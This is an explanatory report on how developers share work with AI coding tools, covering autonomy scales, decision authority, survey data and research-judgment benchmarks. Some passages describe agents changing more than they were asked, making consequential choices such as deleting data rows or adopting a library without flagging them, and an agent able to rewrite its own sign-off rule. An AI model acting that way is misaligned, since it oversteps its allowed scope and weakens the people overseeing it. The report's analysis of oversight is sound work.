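# Human-AI collaboration in software development: role boundaries, decision authority and over-reliance

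## How software is written with AI

Human-AI collaboration in software development means that people and AI tools share the work of making software. Most of the tools run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text and code to produce more of both on request. Programmers have long used tools such as compilers, which translate human-readable code into machine instructions and do exactly what the code specifies. An AI tool starts from a looser description, often a sentence or two of ordinary English, and fills in whatever the description left open. This makes the tools useful, but it also means that people have to decide who makes which choices, who checks the result and who is responsible for it.

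### One small change, from report to release

Suppose a group of river scientists uses a short import script to load its sensor files into a table for analysis. Each row of a file holds a time, a water temperature and a water level. A colleague reports that the average temperature at one station in March is −42 degrees. This happens because the sensor writes −999 when it has no temperature reading, and the script treats that value as a temperature.

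Before anyone edits the script, somebody has to say what it should do instead. A statement of what software must do is a *requirement*, and here it might be "treat −999 as a missing reading". The script could meet this requirement by deleting every row that contains a −999, or by keeping the row and leaving the temperature blank. Choosing how the software will meet its requirement is *design*. The choice matters because deleting the row also throws away a good water level reading.

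Next, a developer (anyone who writes or changes software) edits the *code*, the instructions that the computer follows. Changing two or three lines is enough. The developer also writes a *test*, a small program that runs the code on an input with a known right answer and reports whether the output matches. This test gives the script three rows, one with a temperature of −999, and checks that the average temperature comes from the other two. It passes whether the script blanks the −999 cell or deletes the whole row, so it can't reveal that deleting the row also loses its water level, because a test checks only what its author thought of.

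The developer then makes a *commit*, a saved snapshot of the change with a short note on what it does. Commits go into the repository, which holds the project's files and their history. In a team, the developer opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of code changes that others can check before it goes into the main version. An automatic service usually reruns all the project's tests on it. A colleague does a *code review*, reading the proposed change to find faults and decide whether to accept it. A reviewer who knows the sensors might remember that an older model writes −99 instead, and send the change back.

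Once the reviewer accepts the change, it becomes part of the main version. *Deployment* then puts that version where people use it, in this case on the server that imports new files every night. Any mistake not caught by then goes into the group's data.

### Three kinds of tool

AI can enter this sequence in three ways, and they differ mainly in how much the person still does.

Inline completion tools work inside the editor, proposing the rest of the line or the next few lines as the developer types. The developer accepts the proposal with a keystroke or keeps typing. The developer has already found the fault, opened the right file and chosen a fix. The tool saves typing and looking things up, but the developer has to read each proposal. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that programmers using GitHub Copilot, the best-known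 early tool of this sort, spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions.

A chat assistant takes questions in ordinary language. The developer pastes in the script and the strange average, asks what is wrong, and gets back an explanation with some corrected code. The developer then copies that code into the project, runs it, and returns to the chat if it fails. A plain chat assistant has only the information about the project that the developer gives it, so it can't take the water levels into account if nobody mentions them.

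A *coding agent* carries out multi-step software work itself, editing files and running commands as well as suggesting code. Given the colleague's report, it searches the repository for the script, runs it on the March file, finds the −999s, changes the code, writes and runs a test, corrects its mistakes and opens a pull request. It may stop to ask permission to run a command or change a file. Granting that permission is *action approval*, which differs from accepting the code because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished change.

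| Step in the import fix | Inline completion | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | Person | Person, with the assistant's explanation | Agent |
| Choosing to delete the row or blank the cell | Person | Person, perhaps from options the assistant lists | Agent, unless the person has said which |
| Writing the code | Both, a few lines at a time | Assistant drafts, person pastes in and adapts | Agent |
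| Running the tests | Person | Person | Agent |
| Accepting the change | Person | Person | Person, unless the team has waived review |

The second row most affects what people later know about their software. A person using completion or chat at least encounters the choice between deleting and blanking, while an agent can make that choice without anyone noticing there was one.

These are ways of working more than products. GitHub Copilot, for example, began as a completion tool and now also works as an agent. The same language model can be used in all three ways of working. It becomes an agent through the system built around it, which Mandl and Mandl (2026), in *AI-driven Software Development*, call the harness. The harness determines which files the model can see, which actions it may take, how its results are checked and when a person has to approve. Böckeler (2026), in *State of Play*,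 a talk to software engineers in London, traces the same path from autocomplete to autonomous agents and treats building the harness as a growing part of a senior developer's job. The freedom a harness gives an agent varies, and researchers have devised scales of autonomy levels to describe it.

### How many developers use agents

Programmers' use of AI agents at work nearly doubled in about a year. In the 2025 annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, 31% of respondents said they used agents at work. In a smaller follow-up survey of 1,100 people in late April 2026, 59% did. Daily use rose from 14% to 37% over the same period, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). The two samples may not match well, though. The share of respondents who used no AI tools also rose, from 14% to 21%, which could mean that opinion has hardened or that a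 different mix of people answered.

Stack Overflow's full *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) is much larger, with 30,903 responses. Stack Overflow's summary, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), reports that 66% use coding agents and 63% use chatbots, apparently as shares of AI users rather than of all respondents. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), an analysis of the same data by the software consultancy Ardan Labs, reports that 83% of respondents use at least one AI tool. On that basis, agent users would make up about 55% of all respondents. That estimate may be too high, since Stack Overflow's summary elsewhere groups "AI coding assistants/agents" together, and some assistants only complete lines.

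JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, reports far higher numbers. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on its survey of more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July 2026, puts weekly use of agents at work at 90% and daily use at 68%. In January, JetBrains (2026) had found that 90% regularly used an AI tool of *any* kind. Part of the gap with Stack Overflow is probably because JetBrains counted only people who program in their jobs, while Stack Overflow's respondents in April also included students, executives and academics. JetBrains also sells agents, and although it weights its results to correct for respondents' familiarity with its products, weighting cannot remove every difference between people who answer such a survey and people who don't.

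Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part, and frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the invitation, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out. The wording of the question also changed, which makes the years harder to compare. Until 2025 it was about AI tools "in your development process", and in 2026 it was about tools or agents "in your role at work". Still, the rise in use is too steep for the new wording to explain. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023 and 62% in 2024, compared with 83% in 2026. It seems safe to say that more than half of developers now use agents, and that the share is a good deal higher among those who program for a living.

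In the April survey, 28% of academic researchers used agents daily, compared with 40% of full-stack developers, who build both an application's user interface and the server code behind it. About half of the researchers used agents at least occasionally.

JetBrains (2026) asked its respondents how they had produced the previous month's code, which is a better measure of how much work has moved to AI than whether they use it. On average, they said that agents had fully written about 47% of the code, and that they had written 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% without any. These averages add up to 112%, presumably because people chose a band such as "21%–40%" for each kind of code separately. Scaled to total 100%, the agents' share is about 42%. These figures are recollections, not line counts, but they still show a large shift. In 2024, Google reported that AI generated more than a quarter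 of its new code, as Mandl and Mandl recount, and that was then a striking figure for one of the most advanced software companies.

### What current agents can do

An agent in autumn 2026 can easily take a fix like the one to the import script from the report to a tested pull request. Current tools let the model access the whole repository, edit files, execute commands and run tests, so it can check whether its change works and try again if it doesn't. Ardan Labs reports from the 2026 survey that 58% of developers have AI write or improve tests and about half use it to understand unfamiliar code. Mandl and Mandl describe AI being used for requirements, architecture, review and maintenance too, so it has a use at every step that the import fix went through.

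Developers hand some of these steps to AI far more readily than others. In Stack Overflow's October summary, 67% use AI to generate code in areas they know and 61% to find and fix bugs, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems already in use. The 20% figure reflects what developers will entrust to AI, and agents may well be able to do more of that work. Most developers also restrict agents' autonomy. In April, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

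When coding agents go wrong, it is often because they did not do what the person wanted rather than because the code fails to run. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and found that developers stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, took an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. The respondents came from social media, referrals and a paid survey panel, so the survey is better evidence of which problems occur than of how often they do. An agent that deleted the rows with a −999 would be making this kind of mistake, because the code would run, the test would pass and the average would be right, but the water levels would be lost. Whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's change as it stands is therefore a stricter test than whether the change works, and some newer benchmarks measure this.

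Agents also produce changes faster than people can read them. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, reports that teams feel this pressure at code review, where a person still has to understand code they didn't write. Wu and colleagues found a similar tradeoff for individual developers, most of whom said agents had lightened their workload, though many found supervising them mentally demanding.

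### Three risks, and the question of who decides

Developers say they do not trust these tools blindly. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and only 6.6% said they trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. But developers don't always check output that they could verify, and they check less of it as the tools improve and checks find fewer errors.

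The first risk is that people rely on AI more than its work justifies, for example by accepting the import fix because the test passed. The second is that they lose track of what the software does, so that a year later nobody in the group can explain why the water-level record has gaps. The third is that they never build the skill needed to catch the fault, or lose it through lack of practice.

All three are harder to contain when a researcher works alone and has no colleague to open the pull request and ask about the older sensors. Even in a full team, it can be unclear who decided to remove the rows. The agent chose that fix, the developer had asked for a repair without specifying how, and the reviewer accepted a change that looked correct.

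## Levels of autonomy: who acts and who decides

In the import fix, someone has to decide whether a −999 means deleting the whole row or blanking one cell. *Decision authority* is the standing to make a decision like that and have the work follow it. The person who has it often does none of the work. The hydrologist who leads the river project may never open the script, but if she wants the rows kept, the developer keeps them. The developer, who writes all the code, is still free to choose the variable names.

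Acting and deciding are hard to separate in software development because writing code consists largely of making small decisions. Someone fixing a bug has to choose a function, the order of steps and how to handle a line with missing data, and usually does so without asking. When an AI agent writes the code, it makes these decisions unless someone has reserved them for a person. People who delegate work to an agent therefore also delegate some authority, and researchers have developed several scales to describe how much.

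### The five levels

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, used a scale of five autonomy levels to classify what 448 Microsoft developers would accept from AI. They adapted the scale from a 1995 study by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, in which people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. The level is set separately for each task, so a developer might keep AI at L2 for security-critical code and allow L4 for routine scans.

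| Level | Who suggests | Who acts | Who decides | Who may veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, no AI | Person | Person | Person | Does not arise |
| L2, decision support | AI | Person | Person | Does not arise, since the person can ignore the advice |
| L3, consensual | AI or person | AI, and the person too if they wish | Person, through a compulsory sign-off | Person, by withholding the sign-off |
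| L4, monitored | AI | AI | AI, by default | Person, if they choose to step in |
| L5, full automation | AI | AI | AI | Nobody, in the normal run of work |

At L1, the developer opens the March file, spots the −999s, decides to blank the cells and edits the script, all without AI. At L2, the developer asks a chat assistant, which points out the −999s and mentions both ways of handling them. The developer picks one and writes the code. If the developer instead pastes in a function the assistant drafted and then reworks it, the work falls between L2 and L3. Choudhuri and colleagues gave such answers an in-between label.

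At L3, an agent does everything up to opening the pull request, and the main version doesn't change until the developer accepts the request. At L4, the agent merges the change (adds it to the main version) as soon as the tests pass, without waiting for approval. It then notifies the developer, who can reverse the merge. At L5, the agent also puts the new version on the server and leaves only a log entry. Mandl and Mandl call this extreme "zero-touch engineering". They treat it as a limiting case rather than one of their stages of AI adoption, because in practice people still set the goals, check the results and approve them.

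The finished code could be identical at L3, L4 and L5, but the levels differ in what happens if the developer does nothing. At L3 the bug stays, while at L4 and L5 the fix takes effect, along with any mistake in it.

### The two boundaries

Choudhuri and colleagues identify the two steps on the scale that change a developer's job most. One is the *action boundary* between L2 and L3, where AI moves from only advising to producing the work. Past this point, AI can make a choice, such as whether to delete something or blank it, without the developer noticing.

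The *decision-making boundary* lies between L3 and L4, where the person's approval is no longer required but they can still veto an action. The same distinction appears in a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea equipment. At level 5, the machine acts only if the operator consents, and at level 6, it acts unless the operator objects. Later writers called level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception.

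In software, people often veto an AI's work after the AI has done it. Choudhuri and colleagues counted an answer as L4 if the person could override the AI's work afterwards. Reverting code is usually easy because the repository keeps every earlier version, but it doesn't undo what the code did in the meantime, such as deleting rows from a data table.

People seem able to apply the scale consistently. Two researchers separately sorted a sample of the Microsoft answers and agreed very closely, although about 8% of all the answers fell between two levels. But the answers were developers' written descriptions of their preferences, which are easier to classify than an afternoon's work with an agent.

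### Separate levels for separate stages

Giving each task a single level hides how the person and the AI divided the work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives separate levels to gathering information, analyzing it, deciding and acting. In the import fix, an agent might search every sensor file unaided, offer a tentative diagnosis, leave the choice of remedy to the hydrologist and then make the edit. This arrangement is rated L3, but so is one in which the developer does all the searching and diagnosis and the agent types in the answer.

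Choudhuri and colleagues knew this but chose the single scale because giving each task one level let them compare work as different as mentoring and testing. That is a good reason in a survey but a weaker one for a team setting up an agent, because the team has to decide what the agent may search, propose and change anyway.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) uses a similar division. It defines ten levels by assigning four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) to a human, a computer or both. In three of these levels the human selects and the computer implements, but the levels differ in who generates the options. Under "batch processing" the person generates them, like a hydrologist who already knows she wants blank cells. Under "decision support" the person and the computer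 both do, and under a "rigid system" only the computer does. All three would count as L3 if the result needed a sign-off, but the person's role is quite different in each. If an agent offers a choice between deleting the row and filling the gap with the monthly average, the hydrologist may pick one without thinking of a blank cell.

Kaber and Endsley tested their ten levels on thirty university students, who had to eliminate colored boxes before the boxes reached the center of a screen. The students eliminated the most boxes when the computer helped only with implementation, and fewer when it also helped generate strategies. Whether the human, the computer or both did the selecting made no significant difference. Performance therefore depended on which function the computer took over and did not simply rise or fall with the level.

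Clearing boxes off a screen is very different from maintaining software, though. In a reply to later comments by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may poorly describe how operators behave in complex systems. The experiment is a reason to ask which function an agent is taking over, but it provides little evidence of how programmers will perform at any given level.

### Levels named for the person's role

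A different approach starts from the person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they name five levels after what the user does:

1. An *operator* directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any point.
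3. A *consultant* gives preferences and expertise while the agent leads.
4. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for something consequential.
5. An *observer* can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

On this view, autonomy is a design choice, separate from ability. People can give a very capable agent little autonomy by making it ask before every step, or give a weak agent a lot by letting it run a simple job alone.

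The roles distinguish two cases that the five-level scale groups together. An agent that treats the hydrologist as a consultant asks how her group records missing readings. An agent that treats her as an approver decides to delete the rows, then asks for her approval. Both are L3 because they need her answer before the change goes in, but the open question draws on what she knows about water levels, while the request for approval may not.

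The numbers on the two scales don't match. A coding agent that works alone for an hour and then asks the developer to accept a pull request is at level 4 for Feng and colleagues, because the user is an approver, but at L3 for Choudhuri and colleagues, because the sign-off is compulsory. Role names can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' user roles with an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role instead. On the older scale, a "consultant" is an AI that contributes when a person calls on it, at level 2. For Feng and colleagues, it is a person whom the AI consults, at level 3. A team that refers to "level 4" in its rules therefore needs to specify the scale.

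Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level, but it doesn't fit well with their own definition. Testers would run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then add human help step by step until it passed. The least help it needed would set its level. An agent that could pass alone would get level 5 even if its makers had built it to ask for input at every step. The test measures how well an agent can work without people rather than how much people have allowed it to do, which is what a team controls.

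### Four kinds of authority

Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, divide up authority itself. A metamodel is a template for describing ways of working, and theirs has slots for the people and AI agents involved, their tasks, the things they produce and the rules they follow. It separates four kinds of authority:

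- executing a task that someone has assigned
- decomposing a task into smaller ones
- initiating new tasks without a prompt from outside
- reconfiguring the collaboration, for example by changing who takes part or how work passes between them

From these they build levels AL0 to AL4. An AL0 tool has no authority, and an AL1 assistant only makes suggestions. An AL2 agent does only the task it is given, such as fixing the import script. An AL3 agent can also split that task up and start its own sub-tasks, such as checking the files from the older sensors. An AL4 agent can bring in a second agent and send it the fix to review, instead of sending it to the developer. The five-level scale doesn't cover this last power. It treats the sign-off rule as fixed, but an agent that can reconfigure the collaboration may be able to change that rule.

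Hasan and colleagues also hold that no agent has a level of its own. They write the level as a function of three things:

AutonomyLevel = f(Task, Context, CollaborationPattern)

The collaboration pattern covers how the team is organized and how it makes decisions. The researchers' example is a tool in which several AI agents help a user write and rank software requirements. While one agent writes the requirements, the agents playing developer and tester only make suggestions, which puts them at AL1. During ranking, each of them produces its own ranked lists and moves up to AL2, although the agents and the setting are the same. The researchers applied their definitions to an existing tool only on paper. The exercise shows that the definitions can track a change of role, but not whether a team that used them would work any better.

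The four kinds of authority seem more useful than the levels built from them. Agents gain the authority to decompose tasks and the authority to initiate them together at AL3, so no level describes an agent that may split up a task but not start one. None of the four is authority to accept the finished work. In the metamodel, that authority is set in the collaboration pattern, where a team can specify human approval, voting or some other rule. Hasan and colleagues match AL2 to levels 5 and 6 of the undersea scale, so agents at AL2 can differ in who makes the decision. Some need a human's consent to act, while others may act unless a human vetoes the action.

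### Formal and effective authority

All these scales describe how control is supposed to be divided, but people can follow that arrangement exactly and still end up with a different division in practice. Suppose the developer tells the agent to "fix the import", and the agent replaces the script's own file reader with a library, a package of code that outsiders maintain. The average comes out right, the test passes, and the developer accepts a pull request titled "Fix temperature import". Formally, this is L3. But the group now depends on a library that it will have to keep up to date and that may read dates differently from the old script. Nobody asked whether to adopt the library, and the agent's choice stood because no one objected, which is how L4 works.

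*Formal authority* belongs to whoever the rules allow to approve or reject a decision, while *effective authority* belongs to whoever can change the outcome for a reason. Effective authority requires knowing that there is a decision to make, understanding it well enough to have a view, and being able to act before it is hard to undo. The developer had formal authority over the choice of library but no effective authority, because they never noticed there was a choice.

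An agent that treated its user as a consultant might have asked. But Feng and colleagues list as an open problem how an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential enough to raise. In the metamodel, choosing a library is part of executing the task, so the four kinds of authority don't catch it. A written constraint such as "no new libraries without a person's approval" would catch it, provided that someone thought of it in advance.

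A developer can be asked to approve a change and still not really decide on it. Suppose an agent restructures all of a project's import scripts, changing 4,000 lines in 60 files, and the developer scrolls through the changes for a few minutes and accepts them. The developer has given the required sign-off but has barely reviewed the work. Kaber and Endsley regard a person whose only task is to accept or reject a computer's actions as outside the control loop, even when the actions are small. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a "hollow orchestrator", who keeps the job title but can't follow the work that needs approval, so their veto becomes nominal. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may rubber-stamp what an agent submits for approval.

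The developer still has some effective authority, if they use it. They can refuse the change because of its size and ask for pieces small enough to read. They can also run the old and new scripts on last year's files and compare the tables, which would expose missing water levels without anyone reading 4,000 lines. Effective authority comes in degrees and depends on the evidence a person can get as well as how much code they can read.

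A veto can also fail because nobody is there to use it. Suppose the agent merges its change at six in the evening and sends a notice, and the server runs the new version at two in the morning. The developer has eight hours to veto the change but is at dinner or asleep the whole time. The fix is formally at L4, but it goes through exactly as it would at L5. If the new script deletes rows from the group's only copy of the data, reversing the merge at breakfast restores the script but not the rows. L3 is safer here because an unread pull request stays unmerged.

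This problem gets worse as agents get better, because a developer who has received two hundred notices about sound merges has little reason to open the next one. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) argues that the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less able its operators are to take over when needed. Bainbridge (1983) had already noted the irony that, in industrial control, a more advanced system may make the human contribution more crucial.

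### What a single level leaves out

An autonomy level also doesn't measure how much an agent can access. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from *agency*, by which they mean the capacity to act on an intention. Agency grows with the tools an agent has. Their example of high autonomy with low agency is an agent that runs calculations in the background all day, unsupervised, with access only to a calculator. In the river project, an L5 agent confined to a scratch copy of the data could do less damage than an L3 agent that has the server password. Approving the L3 agent's code does not limit the commands the agent runs, so action approval needs a separate level.

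*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organization's own agents by risk, adopts the five user roles and calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels. This works as a first sort, but Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money poses much the same risks as one that can earn money alone. Rating the approver arrangement as safer than letting the agent act alone therefore assumes that the approver pays attention.

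A single scale also implies that more autonomy for the AI means less control for the person. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) rejects this, treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, and aims for high levels of both. An agent could do the whole import fix on a copy of the data, show the hydrologist the March table before and after, and keep the old version ready to restore. The agent would have done nearly all of the work, but she would have more effective authority over the result than she has over a human colleague's fix that she never sees. Both this fix and the 4,000 lines that nobody read would be classified as L3 on the five-level scale.

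A group can keep the five levels and avoid much of this trouble by assigning a level to each question instead of to a whole task. The river scientists might allow L4 for the wording of code comments, require L3 for changes to the scripts, and limit AI to L2 on anything that affects how they treat missing readings or which software they depend on.

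## Which work developers keep for themselves, and why

The river scientists could set a separate limit on AI for each question, but they would still have to choose the limits. Choudhuri and colleagues studied where professional developers set such limits. They emailed a survey to 8,000 developers at Microsoft and received 1,193 replies. After they removed incomplete and careless replies, people with no experience of AI tools, and 412 people whose written answers had no real content, 448 developers remained.

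For each kind of work, the developers wrote where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle and why. Together, the two answers show the highest autonomy level a developer would tolerate. For example, a developer who wants AI to write tests but insists on approving them has a limit of L3. Many developers wrote about several tasks, so there were 1,535 answers to sort.

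Three language models from different companies sorted the answers onto the five levels using the same list of checks, starting with whether the developer refused AI altogether. Each answer got the level that at least two models chose. The models' levels nearly always matched those that the two researchers gave by hand to a sample from 67 developers. However, a brief answer may leave out something its writer would insist on. For example, one developer imagined tests that a manager could describe and AI would then handle. That answer counted as L5, though the developer may not have been thinking about vetoes.

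### Where the limits fall

The median limit was L3, where AI may produce the work but a person has to approve it. 74% of answers were at L3 or below, 10% were at L4 and 16% at L5. These figures slightly overstate developers' caution, because Choudhuri and colleagues assigned answers that fell between two levels to the lower one. Even if all the in-between answers (about 8%) belonged above L3, about two-thirds of answers would still leave the decision with a person.

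The limits varied with the kind of work. Choudhuri and colleagues compared each kind with development (coding, fixing bugs and similar tasks) and reported the differences as *odds ratios*. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is one odds divided by another. The last column below shows what each ratio means for a developer with a 25% chance of accepting more than a given level of autonomy in development work.

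| Kind of work | Median limit | Odds ratio | Chance of accepting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and risk (testing, code review, security) | L3 | 1.67 | 36% |
| Development | L3 | 1 (baseline) | 25% |
| Infrastructure and operations | L3 | 0.79 (may be chance) | 21% |
| Design and planning | L2 | 0.42 | 12% |
| Meta-work (mentoring, communication, learning, documentation) | L2 | 0.33 | 10% |

The low figures for design and meta-work are the most reliable result here. Quality work's lead is less certain because it depends on statistical adjustment for who answered and how they felt about the task. Before adjustment, 26% of answers about quality work were above L3, the same share as for all work combined.

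Developers also treat tasks within each kind of work very differently. In quality work, they would let AI generate tests and run security scans with little or no supervision, but they wanted to approve code reviews and choose which tests to run. In meta-work, many wanted no AI in mentoring or sensitive client conversations, but accepted AI-written documentation if they could approve it. Developers described design mistakes as hard to reverse, and mentoring as a relationship between people. In ten interviews for *Bridging the Socio-Emotional Gap* (Murali Rani, Berntsson Svensson and Feldt, 2026), software practitioners similarly saw AI as an intellectual teammate and not a social partner.

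Developers may not act on this wish. In *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI in the Creativity*, Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson (2026) interviewed 13 software professionals at four companies and found that they increasingly took questions to AI before colleagues, which weakened mentoring. One intern saw asking AI first as considerate to busier people. AI can gradually take over mentoring in this way without anyone on the team deciding that it should.

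### What goes with a lower or higher limit

The developers also rated how valuable each task was, how much they identified with it, how accountable they felt for it, and how mentally demanding it was. Choudhuri and colleagues then checked which ratings predicted whether a developer's limit lay beyond each of the two boundaries.

At the action boundary, where AI starts producing the work, only accountability was clearly linked to developers' choices. Its odds ratio was 0.82 per standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread in the ratings). If a developer had an even chance of letting AI produce the work, feeling one standard deviation more accountable would lower that chance to about 45%. One developer welcomed AI's feedback but refused to let it "handle" any part of a task they had to answer for.

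At the decision-making boundary, where the sign-off becomes optional, identity and demand had opposite effects. For a developer with a 25% chance of giving up the sign-off, identifying one standard deviation more strongly with the task lowers that chance to about 21% (odds ratio 0.78), while finding the task more demanding raises it to about 29% (odds ratio 1.20). Risk tolerance had a larger effect than either (odds ratio 1.46), and experience with AI tools also raised the odds.

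Choudhuri and colleagues conclude from this pattern that the two boundaries depend on different feelings about the work. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks. Accountability had an odds ratio of 0.91 at the decision-making boundary, and identity had an odds ratio of 0.89 at the action boundary. Both point in the same direction as the significant results, and the margins of error overlap widely. It is safer to conclude that accountability and identity both make developers somewhat more protective, and that the survey cannot establish precisely where each one matters.

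Identity also doesn't explain the biggest differences in which kinds of work developers keep for themselves. *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) reports that 97% of developers identified with coding, the highest share for any task, compared with 70% for mentoring. Yet developers were willing to let AI write code and often wanted no AI involvement in mentoring.

*AI Where It Matters* describes a July 2025 survey with exactly the same numbers of invitations, replies and exclusions, so the 448 developers almost certainly answered before today's agents existed. In that earlier analysis, developers who felt more accountable for a task were more open to AI support and used it more. This is compatible with their reluctance at the action boundary, since someone who will be blamed for a mistake has good reason both to want a second opinion and to keep doing the work themselves.

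### The person or the task

Wu and colleagues surveyed agent users about how much autonomy they actually gave their agents. Respondents rated 11 development activities from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Just over half gave testing and documentation a 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning and 39% for security and compliance.

Ratings varied far more between developers than between activities. For example, 12% of respondents supervised agents closely even in testing, and 13% let agents plan independently. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance in the ratings (a measure of how widely they spread), while differences between activities accounted for 2.1%.

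The remaining 70.3% is partly random error, but it may also reflect differences in which activities each developer supervises closely. If one developer supervises testing closely and delegates planning, and another does the reverse, the activity matters to both, but their ratings cancel out in the averages. The 2.1% therefore shows that developers share few rules about which work to delegate, though each may still consider the kind of work when deciding.

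This is mostly consistent with the Microsoft survey, despite that survey's large gaps between kinds of work. The order is similar in both, with testing near the top and planning near the bottom. In the Microsoft results, too, much of the variation in limits came from differences between individual developers. Everything that Choudhuri and colleagues measured, including the kind of work, the four ratings and the developers' traits, explained 7% of the variation (the *marginal R²*). Adding a personal baseline for each developer raised this to 49% (the *conditional R²*). Two developers at the same company could easily have very different limits for the same kind of work.

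Some of that difference may come from how people answer surveys. Some people choose high numbers on any scale, and some write in sweeping terms. Either habit would look like a stable attitude to autonomy. The 49% and the 27.6% also come from different statistical models, so they are not directly comparable.

The two surveys agree least on security. Microsoft developers accepted the most AI autonomy for quality work, which includes security, but agent users gave AI some of the least autonomy on security tasks. This is probably because "security" covers both routine scans, which developers are happy to hand over, and judgments about whether a change is safe. A small field study, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), found a similar divide. Its 22 participants most wanted AI to generate tests, and none wanted help with security-critical work.

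The surveys also measured different things. Choudhuri and colleagues recorded how much autonomy developers would accept, while Wu and colleagues recorded how much developers said they granted. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may influence people more when they grant autonomy than when they consider it in principle. Many agents also apply one set of permissions to a whole session or project, so a developer who wants tighter control over planning than over testing may end up with the same setting for both. Convenience also affects whether developers delegate at all. The most common reason for working without an agent, chosen by 59%, was that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier. About half worked without one to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill.

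For the river group, the control an agent gets may therefore depend on who is using it that day. Neither survey shows that these limits are good. A limit based on someone's attitude to risk needs a better justification before it becomes a rule. Developers' own explanations include three possible justifications: people judge better than AI, people have to answer for the result, and making decisions is part of what makes work meaningful.

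### Whether people judge better

Many developers kept design work because they doubted that AI could do it well. In *AI Where It Matters*, developers said that design needs knowledge of the field and a long-term view, and that AI tends to propose familiar, dated solutions. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, a further analysis of the July 2025 survey, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) found that developers also protected tasks they thought AI could plausibly handle, and concluded that better models alone are unlikely to change which tasks developers keep. Choudhuri and colleagues are less sure in their later paper on the five levels, where they say the next model release may change this.

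Human judgment is a reason to keep a decision only while humans judge better than AI. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of this judgment in *TasteVal*, choosing which experiments to run and drawing conclusions from them. They built eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. In each run, a "Researcher", either an AI model or one of 24 human experts, described an experiment, a fixed AI coding agent carried it out and reported back, and the Researcher decided what to try next. The human experts were not allowed AI help with these choices. Every Researcher had 40 hours on one high-end chip.

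The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time to match the experts. Its efficiency was 2.3 times that of the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The result is evidence against any general claim that people choose technical steps better than AI does.

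The problems did suit AI in some ways. Each had a quick, reliable score, and someone else had already chosen the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the comparison disadvantages the model because the experts had been able to see their scores. The strongest experts were also better at recognizing luck. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. The models and the experts differed little in originality, since neither group submitted anything that the graders classed as a true invention.

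Two other benchmarks come closer to testing judgment about what is worth doing, and AI does worse on both. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs (guessing would give 50%). Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. However, they had selected pairs that a researcher felt confident about and scored clearly differently, which makes agreement between people easier. Before this selection, and before the researchers discussed the proposals, estimated agreement was just 53%, so expert judgment of this sort seems to depend heavily on discussion.

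*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature published up to 2025, then compared them with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. They often had the right topic but not the specific approach. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing their source rated the unmatched ones lowest, which suggests that these were not generally good ideas that researchers had missed. Several of the six models were small and cheap, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the best current models might do better.

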